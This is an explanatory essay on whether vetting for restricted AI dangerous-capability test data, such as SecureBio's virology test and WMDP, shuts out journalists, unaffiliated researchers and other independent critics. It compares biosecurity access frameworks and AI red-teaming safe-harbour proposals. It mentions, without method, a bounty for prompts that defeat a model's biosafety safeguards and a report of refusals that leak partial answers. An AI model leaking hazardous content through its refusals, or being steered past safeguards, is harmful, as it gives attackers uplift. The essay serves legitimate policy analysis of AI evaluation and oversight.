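# Whether vetting for restricted AI evaluation data excludes independent critics

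## What restricted evaluation data is and how access is decided

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI system could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by spreading a virus, attacking a power grid or making a chemical weapon. AI companies run such tests before they release a model, and governments and outside research groups run their own. Some tests are public, but others use restricted evaluation data, which means test questions, answers, tasks or scoring material that the owner gives only to approved people. Vetting means the checks an applicant must pass to get access, and the gatekeeper is the person or body that decides whether to grant it.

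Owners vet applicants to keep the material away from attackers and off the open web. The same checks may turn away independent critics, people who examine an AI system or a test without depending on its maker for pay, permission or continued access. Some of these critics are unaffiliated researchers, with no university, company, government body or established nonprofit behind them. Others are journalists, or scholars at universities that the people vetting them have never heard of. Little of the evidence on whether vetting excludes such critics directly concerns evaluation data. Most of it concerns access to AI models, biological data or online platforms' data, and it applies only partly to evaluation data because a leak does different damage in each case.

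### What a test contains

The Virology Capabilities Test is a useful example because its makers have described it in some detail. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, built it with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and the team dropped any that a non-expert could answer with a web search, leaving 322, of which 221 include an image. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, shows a photograph of the result and lists several possible explanations. The test-taker has to pick every correct one. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test in 2025.

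Other tests use tasks instead of questions. In ABC-Bench, another SecureBio test, an AI agent designs DNA fragments and writes code for a laboratory robot. Uplift studies compare people working with and without AI help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, is funding one with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, according to the Forum's update *Latest from the FMF*. In it, novices attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, one group with an AI model and the other with only the internet.

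### Why owners restrict the material

The first worry is information hazard, the risk that spreading true information will cause harm, for example by giving an attacker a useful method. A good question about a dangerous procedure reveals where people get stuck, and the answer key gives the solution. This worry is more serious for some tests than for others. SecureBio left out a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous, and describes the remaining techniques as standard methods used daily in beneficial research.

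Careful question writing can make it unnecessary to restrict much of the material. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They wrote questions about knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge or leads up to it. Two additional experts then checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers advised on U.S. export controls. Li and colleagues took these steps so they could publish the questions, because they believed private benchmarks hold back research on reducing misuse. The questions that reviewers found especially hazardous stayed in a private set, according to the Center for AI Safety's accompanying announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*.

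A separate problem is contamination, in which a test loses its value because its questions enter a model's training data. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, and if that text includes the questions and answers, a model can score well from memory. The score then stops measuring ability. One careless recipient can cause this without intending any harm, by uploading the file to a public site. Vetting for this risk therefore needs to establish whether an applicant will look after the file, which is a different question from whether they might build a weapon.

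Evaluation data may also be restricted because it has commercial value. The WMDP questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio now licenses its evaluations to several leading AI companies and has added further benchmarks that it does not make public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a 2025 proposal on how to report biological safety tests, treats both hazard and proprietary value as grounds for withholding datasets. On commercial grounds, a journalist who poses no special danger could be refused for not being a customer. An applicant who is refused without explanation may be unable to tell which of these reasons applied.

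### Four things an outsider may want

People who complain about "access" can mean at least four things: the test items, the model, the full results, or permission to publish. People often have one without the others.

Access to a test's questions lets people check whether the test is any good. Within days of WMDP's public release, its maintainers corrected some of the cybersecurity questions after Timothée Chauvin pointed out a fault in the order of the answer choices, according to a copy of the project's notes in Ecosyste.ms' *The WMDP Benchmark*. On the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio itself noticed a few cases where AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key. An outsider would need the questions to work out whether the models or the experts are right.

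Evaluators can publish results without releasing the test questions. SecureBio publishes a dashboard of all its model scores, covering nine companies and more than a dozen measures. Anyone can see that a model has outscored the experts, but not which questions it got wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal would similarly make headline findings and an example question public, but keep detailed analysis within "trusted networks", such as government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key vendors. Private datasets would generally go only to model developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need them for a decision, and neither list mentions journalists.

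Anyone with a subscription can question a released model. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a released model can hide what it is able to do. They also distinguish the depth of access to a model from information about it and time to test it. They found that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators could often only send prompts and read the replies, and typically had days instead of weeks for testing. An academic who obtains the virology questions has even less access, and can run them only on models that are already public.

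Permission to publish can vary widely even for a single model, as two arrangements for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show. From April 2 to April 9, 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions with the company's biological content filter switched off. It used its own questions and published a long report. The model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every expert who had taken it. The report also included a finding that OpenAI probably did not welcome, that the model's refusals sometimes contained part of the answer.

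Later that month OpenAI invited applications to its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, in which testers try to defeat the same model's safeguards. The program offered $25,000 for one prompt that gets the model to answer all five biosafety questions. A non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, output, finding and communication, so a successful tester could not disclose how they defeated the safeguards.

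Sometimes a third party controls the release of results. In the Frontier Model Forum's laboratory study, a review by an advisory board of biosafety and national security experts determines whether and when the results are released.

### From request to withdrawal

An application usually begins with an email or a short web form. For the virology test, applicants write to a member of SecureBio's staff. OpenAI asks applicants to the later rounds of its bounty scheme for their name, affiliation and a description of their experience.

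The owner decides how requests are handled. Hugging Face, a site where researchers host AI models and datasets, describes its standard process in *Gating Group Collections*. By default, anyone who agrees to share their contact details is approved automatically, so the process records users more than it checks them. If the owner switches to manual review, an administrator accepts or rejects each request, and a rejected user cannot ask again. Waiting times vary widely. SecureBio tells applicants for one of its datasets to write in if nothing has arrived within 24 hours. Biohub, which runs a platform of AI models for biology, warns in *Request for Research Access* that reviews may take up to 30 days, though its applicants are seeking restricted uses of its models, not access to a test.

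Approval normally comes with a data use agreement, a contract that sets out what a recipient can do with restricted material and may limit publication. The agreement can be a single sentence above a form's submit button or a signed non-disclosure agreement.

On Hugging Face, an owner can also remove any approved user at any time, even one who was approved automatically. Removal stops further downloads but does not delete files the user has already saved, so for those the owner has to rely on the agreement.

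### Kinds of gate, and ways of being kept out

Gatekeepers use different criteria to decide who gets access, and a single evaluation can have more than one access check. An affiliation check establishes whether the applicant belongs to a recognised institution, often by email address or track record. It can be part of a wider scheme that ties access to risk, such as the one in NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026).

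Developer approval means that the company behind an AI system decides who may study it. This matters most for access to models, especially unreleased ones, which no one can test unless the developer agrees. Someone who already has a set of questions can run them on a public model without asking the developer for special access.

A sponsor relationship is a funding or partnership tie that gives a party early, fuller or exclusive access. The best-known case is FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI paid for, but the virology test also has such a tie. The Frontier Model Forum supported its development through a grant programme, the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". So the companies whose models are tested can get the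 questions through their own industry body, while everyone else has to write to SecureBio and wait for an answer. This may be sensible, since developers must fix a dangerous model, but it gives them easier access than outsiders who might want to check the results.

Any of these gates can exclude a critic in four ways:

- The gatekeeper refuses the request. If the applicant would have used the material safely, this is a false refusal.
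- The critic never applies, having read the terms and concluded that there is no point.
- The critic gets in, but on restrictive terms that rule out publishing what they find.
- The gatekeeper withdraws access later, perhaps after an unwelcome article.

The last two can have an effect even if no one enforces them. A researcher who expects to need next year's test as well may soften their criticism now. This kind of self-censorship, by people who fear losing access or being punished for what they publish, is called a chilling effect.

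Some of these exclusions are harder to count than others. An administrator on Hugging Face sees lists of pending, accepted and rejected users. Those lists don't include people who read the conditions and left without applying, and they don't show who has withheld a finding. A gatekeeper could therefore report a refusal rate near zero while keeping out most of the critics who wanted to see the material.

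### Two gates and three applicants

Consider a freelance reporter, a retired virologist and a PhD student in Nairobi, each of whom wants to see restricted material.

According to a copy of its web page, SecureBio's *Virology Capabilities Test* dataset is free on request to "any organization with a track record" in biosecurity or AI safety, subject to export restrictions. SecureBio gives as examples model developers, research organisations, academic institutions and government agencies, while the Frontier Model Forum describes the audience as safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on the safety of AI in biology.

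On a literal reading, the reporter does not qualify, having neither an organisation nor a record in the field. Selling the story to a newspaper first would probably not help, because few newspapers have a record in biosecurity either. The retired virologist may have forty years of relevant experience, but the terms require an organisation with a record. SecureBio recruited its question writers as individuals, at a conference and by email, and required at least one year of graduate-level research experience. Oddly, then, a retired virologist could have helped to write the test and still not qualify to receive it. The virologist's former university might vouch for them if they still have ties.

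The student's case is less clear. SecureBio lists universities among its examples, but a virology department that has never worked on biosecurity or AI safety may not have the required record. If the student's thesis is on AI and biological risk, the student fits the Forum's wording but might not fit SecureBio's. Export restrictions add to the uncertainty, because under U.S. rules an owner may need a licence to send some technical material abroad, depending on the material and the destination. The terms name no countries, so the student can only find out by asking. All three might succeed if SecureBio reads its terms generously, but it's impossible to tell from the wording alone whether it does.

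The second restriction is much easier to pass. It covers the WMDP-Bio forget corpora, collections of scientific papers for testing "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training. The corpora are closely related to evaluation data but contain no test questions. Li and colleagues assembled them from the papers that the biology questions were based on, all of which they found through PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. The hazard is presumably in the selection, since it shows which papers matter.

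On the request form, SecureBio asks for a name, an email address, all institutional affiliations and the names of any collaborators. Applicants with no affiliation may type "N/A", and academics name their supervisor. All applicants agree not to share the files with anyone except the listed collaborators without explicit permission.

All three could complete this form truthfully in five minutes. Being allowed to enter "N/A" doesn't guarantee approval, but a turnaround of about a day suggests that the check is light. The sharing rule would be a practical problem for the reporter, who would have to either name at the start any expert who will look over the papers or go back for permission. But nothing on the form limits what a recipient may write about the material.

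The form may also no longer be in use. A later copy of the project notes on Ecosyste.ms omits the instruction to request the biology corpus separately and directs readers to Hugging Face instead, where the Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* collection lists the corpus alongside the public questions.

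## The case for vetting by institution and track record

SecureBio's terms for the virology test ask for an organisation with a track record, which the freelance reporter and the retired virologist both lack. Defenders of such a rule don't have to claim that these people are dangerous. They can argue that an owner has to decide somehow, with little time and less information, and that asking about an institution is the best quick check available. The argument has five premises:

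1. Some of the material would make an attacker more capable.
2. Once the material leaks, nobody can take it back.
3. A gatekeeper cannot tell from an application what the applicant intends.
4. An institution knows its own people and can punish them, so it can supply assurance that the gatekeeper lacks.
5. Checking for an institution costs very little.

If all five hold, an owner can reasonably refuse people without an affiliation, while accepting that some of them would have been perfectly safe.

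The most detailed versions of this case are two proposals from early 2026. Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant, and Greg Butchello wrote one for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security. The other is *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026). Both concern biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins and viruses. Neither deals with test data, so their reasoning needs some adjustment before it applies there.

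### What a leak would add

The worry about hazard is clearest for data that could train a dangerous model. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on a narrow band of biological data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. They worry about datasets that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads, because a model could learn from them how to design a more dangerous virus. A few hundred test questions probably contain too little to teach a model much, so their danger lies mostly in what a human reader could learn from the answers. SecureBio describes the methods in its virology test as standard, so the premise that the answers are hazardous looks weak for that test, though it is much stronger for the private WMDP questions.

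Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the data proposal, told Axios that experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI systems will be able to do, so it is worth preventing the worst case even when nobody knows when it might arrive. That is a fair reason for caution, but on its own it would justify restricting almost anything, and its defenders don't go that far. The data proposal would keep most biological data open, and Carter and Butchello want no checks on the least risky tools. So even on the defenders' view, an owner has to grade the material by risk before asking anyone for an affiliation. Owners of biological resources told NTI that they often did this grading ad hoc and with limited guidance.

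The claim that nobody can undo a release is harder to dispute. NTI warns that when a developer shares every part of a model openly, some version of it will probably always be available. The same goes for a file of questions. This favours caution, because an owner can later reverse a wrong refusal but not a wrong release.

This asymmetry, though, is a much stronger argument against posting the file publicly than against sending it to one more named person who has signed an agreement. Every extra recipient adds some risk of a leak, even one at a famous university. Wrongly refusing someone can also do lasting damage if that person would have found a fault in the test before a company relied on it to release a model. And where the only worry is contamination, the owner can write new questions, which is expensive but a different kind of loss from giving an attacker a working method.

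### Why ask about the institution

Feldman and colleagues would ask whether a tool's user can be trusted, because inspecting what people do with the tool and blocking anything dangerous fails. Software can compare a new protein or gene sequence with known pathogens, but it misses designs that resemble nothing known, and no program can reliably predict whether an unfamiliar sequence is harmful. Banks already vet users under "know your customer" rules, which require them to verify who a customer is and then watch the account for suspicious patterns.

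Knowing where an applicant works doesn't show what they intend. Feldman and colleagues accept this and say that a hostile state could set up a front institution, and that a genuine employee could misuse a tool slowly and carefully. They reply that the check works mainly by deterring lone actors and making misuse traceable, because a person with a job and a supervisor has more to lose and investigators know where to look. This seems right, but a data owner can get much of the traceability by verifying an independent applicant's identity and having them sign an agreement. An institution adds leverage because it can suspend or dismiss someone.

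Governments can strengthen that leverage by holding the institution accountable too. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a synthetic DNA policy that does this for federally funded laboratories. Laboratories that violate it can lose their funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* These penalties give a university good reason to supervise its staff. No comparable penalty protects test data, whose owner can usually only refuse to deal with the university again or sue over a broken agreement.

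Most affiliation checks only confirm a university email address, which shows that the applicant works or studies there but not that anyone at the university has read the request. An owner who wants the assurance in the fourth premise has to ask the institution to vouch for the applicant. That takes more work, and administrators have a reason to refuse because they would be blamed if something went wrong and would gain little if a member of staff, let alone an outsider, published a good critique of a test.

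The last premise, that vetting takes few resources, is mostly true of the simplest check. Many of the people NTI interviewed thought that confirming an email address and an affiliation could reduce risk without burdening users much. But NTI warns that tool developers with few resources or high staff turnover could struggle to keep it up, and that stricter checks would need continuing support. The simple check also takes few resources partly because the harm from wrongful refusals falls on the people refused. Defenders can answer that a small nonprofit's realistic alternative may be to share with nobody, or only with friends. One foundation in NTI's case studies distributes biological datasets to partners who ask by email, and has seen no need for formal checks because it has mostly dealt with people it already knew. A published rule that admits anyone from a recognised university is fairly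 open compared with that arrangement.

### NTI's four risk levels

Carter and Butchello base their framework on the principles that access rules should depend on how risky a tool is and that security has to be balanced against fair access. A developer first places the tool on one of four levels by considering how someone could misuse it. A tool's level rises if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or can work across many organisms.

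The level then determines the checks, but a developer that keeps the model on its own servers and lets people send it requests can apply the checks for the level below.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Checks before downloading the full model | Checks before using a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | None | None |
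| 2 (low) | General model of protein or genome sequences, without laboratory validation | Contact details and affiliation | None |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | The above, plus identity and scientific record | Contact details and affiliation |
| 4 (high) | Learns from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on how variants behave | The above, plus project plans | Contact details, affiliation, identity and scientific record |

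At level 2, an automated test checks the applicant's email address or phone number, and then the gatekeeper looks at their institution or group. At level 3, the gatekeeper might call the applicant or ask for government identification, and look for publications, conference appearances or a relevant employer. The gatekeeper may also require a training course on preventing misuse, if one exists. At level 4, the gatekeeper reads the project plans and either checks them against sources such as grant documents or contacts a colleague who knows the work.

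Hosted access can come with lighter vetting because the host can notice odd patterns of requests, screen requests for dangerous pathogens and refuse to answer. Someone who has downloaded the model can strip out its safeguards and pass it on. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use the hosted version, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the trained model. Carter and Butchello argue that hosting also widens access in practice, because many people who could legally download a model lack the computers or skills to run it.

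For people without a conventional employer, the details of the checks matter more than the headings. At level 2, NTI lists an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group and a "reasonable explanation of affiliation". A retired virologist who belongs to a professional society could probably pass. At level 3, papers and an ORCID (a public identifier for researchers) count, and a gatekeeper can accept a reasonable explanation when nothing else settles the matter. Level 4 has no such alternatives, because all the suggested evidence comes from a funder or an institution. The reporter would have trouble sooner, at level 2, unless the gatekeeper accepted that a newspaper or a journalists' association has a legitimate interest in biological AI.

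In one sentence of the framework, Carter and Butchello say that gatekeepers should treat transparency, reproducibility and peer review as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. This could help critics a good deal, since a gatekeeper who followed the advice couldn't dismiss an application merely because the applicant wanted to check someone else's work.

They also admit that measures of legitimacy are often biased against people at newer, poorer or less traditional institutions, particularly in the Global South. Several interviewees asked for flexible criteria, and one wanted a human to decide instead of an automated check. The admission is more credible because it comes from people who favour vetting, but it doesn't show how many people such measures turn away. Evidence on how they affect African researchers, for instance, has to come from elsewhere.

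### Who contributed to the framework

The framework is based on expert opinion. Its authors conducted interviews about six cases, then interviewed 15 more people and circulated a draft before an online workshop on September 24, 2025. The 30 people on the published list of contributors all work for organisations based in the United States or Europe, mostly research bodies, funders and biosecurity groups, and none work for a news outlet. Interviews like these are good for finding out what gatekeepers worry about, but they are unlikely to reach many people who were refused access or never applied.

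NTI doesn't name the organisations in its case studies, but it describes their arrangements, which vary widely. An American national laboratory shares design systems with vetted collaborators, and the funders generally decide whom to vet. Outsiders can use its most sensitive systems, which combine AI with experiments, only on site and under direct supervision. A second national laboratory has a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the United States. It runs scenarios for federal agencies and briefs them on the results, but gives nobody else access, and its staff say this has seriously limited where they can publish. An international vaccine collaboration expects users worldwide and hasn't yet worked out how to vet them. A funder of biological models is considering requiring valid academic credentials, which would exclude the reporter outright.

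The remaining case is the closest to evaluation data. A small international organisation has a tool that disguises the genetic sequences of toxins and pathogens to test whether DNA companies' screening software still catches them. It also holds records of which sequences got through, and these test results would show an attacker where the screening fails. The organisation is considering access tiers based on identity, some affiliation with the life sciences and a reasonable explanation for the request, along with a data use agreement. It expects to spend staff time on every applicant, and perhaps money on lawyers. The hazard premise clearly holds in this case, and an affiliation "with the life sciences community" is an easier requirement to meet than a university job.

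### Know Your Scientist and the person with no institution

Feldman and colleagues give institutions a much larger role. In the first of their three tiers, a researcher applies to their own institution, which confirms their identity, considers the proposed use and vouches for them. The company or laboratory hosting the tool keeps a list of trusted institutions, which it might choose based on whether they have a biosafety committee, federal research funding, a clean record or an existing relationship with the host. The host also refuses anyone who is on a government sanctions list or has been convicted under biological weapons laws.

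The second tier screens what users produce. If someone who claims to study mitochondria starts generating sequences that look like influenza, the system flags this for human review. The third tier looks for patterns over time, and a person has to review the case before the host suspends anyone. An institution that keeps vouching for people who cause trouble can lose access for all its staff.

A person with no institution needs a sponsor, such as a university or company, to submit the request, vet them and take responsibility for them afterwards. The retired virologist has a reasonable route, since a former department may be willing to do this. The reporter's prospects are poor, because a university press office has no obvious reason to accept responsibility for a stranger who might embarrass one of its partners, and the university's biosafety staff would have to do the work. Kevin Esvelt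 of MIT already expects the new DNA policy to add heavily to biosafety officers' workload (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

Feldman and colleagues propose counting an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. But institutions refuse for many reasons, including lack of time, fear of liability and dislike of the applicant's opinions, and a host can't tell whether a refusal came from one of these or from real suspicion. An independent critic who asks five universities and gets five refusals would look more dangerous than one who never asked.

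They argue that few people would lose anything they need. They see little reason for an unaffiliated person who isn't doing cutting-edge biology to have independent access to a tool that could help design a pandemic pathogen. Most designs are also useless until someone tests them in a laboratory, which requires an institution anyway. This argument is persuasive for the most powerful design tools, but less so for someone who wants to find out whether a tool's safeguards work, because that person may never need a laboratory.

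Such a person could also be removed after admission, because the grounds for removal include circumventing safety measures, which is part of testing safeguards. Hosts would share lists of people they had removed, so one host's mistake could shut a critic out of several tools. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and review times to each host because hosts differ in their resources and the threats they face, but making appeals optional seems unwise when hosts share a blacklist.

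### What DNA companies ask their customers

Both proposals borrow from companies that make synthetic DNA to order. An industry consortium issued recommendations for checking these companies' customers in 2009, and the US government issued its own guidance in 2010, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). Later guidance from the US health department, HHS (2023), recommends that suppliers verify every customer's identity. Suppliers check whether the customer has a legitimate use only when an order contains a "sequence of concern", such as part of a dangerous virus.

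For that second check, HHS's *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023) lists a dozen kinds of evidence, including institutional affiliation, publications, a research plan, a grant number and a business licence. The guide works through the case of an amateur biologist with no institution who orders hundreds of short DNA strands to her home. No strand is a concern alone, but together they could form parts of plum pox virus, which infects fruit trees. The supplier offers to send everything except the suspicious strands and asks for more information about those. She replies with a research plan, several peer-reviewed articles on storing data in DNA and a newspaper clipping about her part in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. The supplier then fills the whole order.

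The customer is hypothetical, and she might have faced more difficulty if the government regulated the virus. Still, the example shows officials accepting a track record in place of an institution. Similarly, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) asks for a name, an address, a purpose and at least one further item, such as a publication history or an ORCID, all of which an individual can supply.

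On paper, the model that Feldman and colleagues invoke is more open to unaffiliated people than their own proposal. Practice can be stricter than the guidance. NTI reports that for high-risk orders, DNA companies often want documents proving the institution's legitimacy and a signed approval from its biosafety officer, which is more than NTI asks for even at level 4. The American rules are changing too. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces the move from voluntary industry practice to government action, and the November policy continues it by requiring federally funded laboratories to buy only from suppliers that verify their customers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, that policy will replace the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance once it is fully in force. The current route for amateurs may therefore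 change or close.

Sentinel Bio, which paid for NTI's framework, wants more than 80% of DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants buying DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers, but sets no numerical target for that. Without a target for false refusals, a supplier has little reason to count them. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. That makes sense for DNA, but a test owner who was equally vague about its criteria would leave honest applicants guessing, and NTI itself asks for transparent criteria.

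### How far this carries over to test data

A design tool can keep producing new, possibly dangerous designs for as long as someone has it. A test file contains a fixed set of questions and answers, so a leaked one usually gives an attacker less than a leaked design tool would. Carter and Butchello ask for no checks on level 1 tools partly because software alone doesn't supply anyone with biological material, and that reason applies at least as well to a list of questions. On hazard alone, SecureBio's virology test might belong at level 2, where group membership can substitute for an employer. The private WMDP questions and the records of failed DNA screening plausibly belong higher.

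Once someone has downloaded a test, the owner can't watch how they use it, so the second and third tiers of *Know Your Scientist* have nothing to monitor. Feldman and colleagues say that verifying identity without monitoring cannot detect gradual misuse. An owner who sends out a file therefore relies almost entirely on the first check, which is a reason to make that check more careful. But affiliation need not be the only way to pass it, because the owner could instead read the applicant's previous work or speak to them.

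Biosecurity vetting fits evaluation data worst where the owner's main fear is contamination. NTI's levels measure how much a tool could help someone cause harm, and a biosafety committee knows about pathogens and laboratories. Neither helps much in judging who will look after a file. A gatekeeper would do better to ask where the applicant will store the file and who else can open it, and a freelancer can answer those questions as well as a professor.

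The DNA supplier's handling of the amateur biologist's order may be the most useful thing to copy. It offered to send the harmless part and asked for evidence only about the rest. A test owner could likewise release low-risk questions on easy terms, as WMDP's makers did with most of theirs, and ask about institutions and track records only for questions that would help an attacker.

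## The case that vetting keeps critics out

Critics of vetting object that an owner can release its harmless questions to everyone and still decide alone who sees the rest. They argue that a gatekeeper with something to lose from bad findings will prefer applicants who seem unlikely to produce any. Even a gatekeeper with nothing to lose will find it easier to approve people it knows or who come from universities it knows. Among those who get in, the chilling effect leads some to soften what they publish or pick a less awkward subject. As a result, published criticism is milder than it would be if any competent person could see the questions.

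Only the preference for friendly applicants requires a bad motive. An honest gatekeeper with forty applications and one afternoon to review them will still approve familiar names first, and the people it approves will still worry about keeping their access next year. To answer the whole argument, an owner has to show that it acts in good faith, that strangers get a fair reading, and that approved users can publish harsh findings without losing access.

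A developer that controls access to evaluation data may not want outsiders to show that its model is dangerous. SecureBio has no such model to protect, but a published list of mistakes in an answer key could put off the AI companies that license its tests. That gives SecureBio an incentive to exclude critics, but it doesn't show that SecureBio has ever refused anyone for that reason.

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher, made a broader version of the structural claim in a 2021 essay, *The Steep Cost of Capture*. Whittaker argued that academic AI research depends on computing power and data that a handful of companies control, so those companies can shape what gets studied without forbidding anything. The argument fits research on models better than it fits test data, because checking a few hundred questions requires permission to see them but no special hardware.

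### Seven companies' rules for outside testers

The best-known statement of the case, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), is about access to models. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) It compares the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere, including whether each company had a programme for outside researchers, promised not to sue them, and let people appeal account suspensions.

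OpenAI, Meta and Cohere had researcher programmes and Anthropic had a partial one, but no company offered full legal protection. The terms of service generally banned routine safety testing, such as getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and let the company close an account without giving a reason. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, although they described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

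The findings on the researcher programmes bear most directly on vetting. Companies often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected, and applicants without contacts sometimes heard nothing at all. Researchers had a "strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Part of the explanation may be that the companies had assigned few staff to a long queue of applications. But a backlog also favours applicants with contacts, because they can ask an employee to find their form.

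The review of policies is solid evidence, since anyone could read the same terms and check it. The accounts of favouritism and fear are weaker, because they come from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. Longpre and colleagues point out that this sample leaves out people who never started such research or were deterred by the legal risk. That probably makes deterrence look rarer than it was. But the people in these conversations were also proposing new protections for themselves, and they did not report how many applicants each programme refused.

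They also leave motive open, writing that companies restrict safety research "whether intentional or not". In a follow-up policy brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) write more bluntly that few companies let researchers test their systems, for fear of exposing flaws.

The case of Midjourney, an image-generator company, comes closest to supporting the blunter claim. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the 2024 paper and had found what Southen and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". It also changed its terms to threaten penalties for this kind of testing. Midjourney had an obvious interest in avoiding copyright claims, so a hostile motive is plausible. But its rules already banned generating infringing images, and a company enforcing that ban mechanically would also have suspended Southen.

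### How developers choose among applicants

Later in 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen studied outside researchers' access to closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Their study, *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, was supported by the Mozilla Foundation and covered the same companies except Meta, whose model anyone could download. They read the companies' documents and interviewed researchers.

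Developers typically asked applicants to describe themselves and their research plans. Harrington and Vermeulen accept that these questions are reasonable, but they worry that the answers let developers pass over work that is commercially threatening or doesn't interest them. Cohere and OpenAI published the topics they most wanted to see, which may lead applicants to choose those topics before any proposal has been refused. Anthropic donated model credits to a US government programme for researchers, but not for research on model safety.

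The clearest example of selection by familiarity comes from OpenAI, which acknowledged that the outsiders who tested GPT-4 before release were disproportionately English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. OpenAI presumably didn't intend to exclude others, and it later recruited a more varied network of testers.

Affiliation requirements can also exclude critics through how they define a researcher. EU copyright law and the EU's rules on access to online platforms' data define a researcher by membership of a research organisation. Harrington and Vermeulen note that this may leave out people at organisations that also campaign, where many researchers on AI's social effects work. A test owner who copied the definition would admit a university virologist but might refuse one employed by a pressure group.

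The Mozilla study only partly corroborates the earlier paper. Harrington and Vermeulen cite Longpre and colleagues on favouritism at OpenAI and understaffed application queues, but report no new evidence of either. They also did not compare accepted applications with rejected ones, which would be necessary to show that developers disfavour critics.

### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, an agreement not to sue people who test a company's systems in good faith and report flaws responsibly. In the United States, a company might otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. OpenAI had already accused the *New York Times* of hacking ChatGPT while the newspaper was preparing a lawsuit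 against OpenAI.

The size of the legal risk is uncertain. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that the US Supreme Court narrowed the computer fraud law in 2021, and that someone who sends prompts through their own account has arguably broken only the terms of service. An unaffiliated researcher with no legal department may still decide not to take the risk.

Under this proposal, testers would be judged afterwards by their conduct, and the company wouldn't have the final say on what counts as good faith. A freelance reporter would therefore have the same protection as a professor. Defenders of vetting can fairly object that judging people afterwards works for a chatbot, whose owner can fix a flaw, but not for a dangerous file that has already leaked.

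The second promise is a technical safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from losing their accounts. Somebody then has to tell researchers from attackers, and Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do it:

- The company lets universities, nonprofits or a government programme approve researchers. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for social media data.
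- The company keeps the decision but publishes its criteria, answers within a fixed time, gives reasons and hears appeals, ideally with independent reviewers.

Like a sponsor in *Know Your Scientist*, the intermediary would be responsible for any misuse, so it might avoid people it doesn't know. Longpre and colleagues also concede that companies might choose only a few partners and leave out the more critical organisations. Their second option does more for someone without an institution, because the company would at least explain why it refused access.

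A promise not to sue does little for someone who can't get a restricted test, but it could help an approved user who wants to publish one harmless but faulty question and fears breaking the data use agreement. Written reasons for decisions, deadlines and appeals would work for test data with almost no changes, and access committees in other fields already use some of them.

### What companies have changed

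Some companies responded to the 2024 paper. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its legal protection to some research on model safety. Anthropic later began paying people who found general methods of defeating its safeguards in areas such as biological weapons. Cohere permitted stress testing but made no explicit legal promise. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. But in February 2025, Klyman and colleagues concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection and that companies still generally chose who took part in their programmes.

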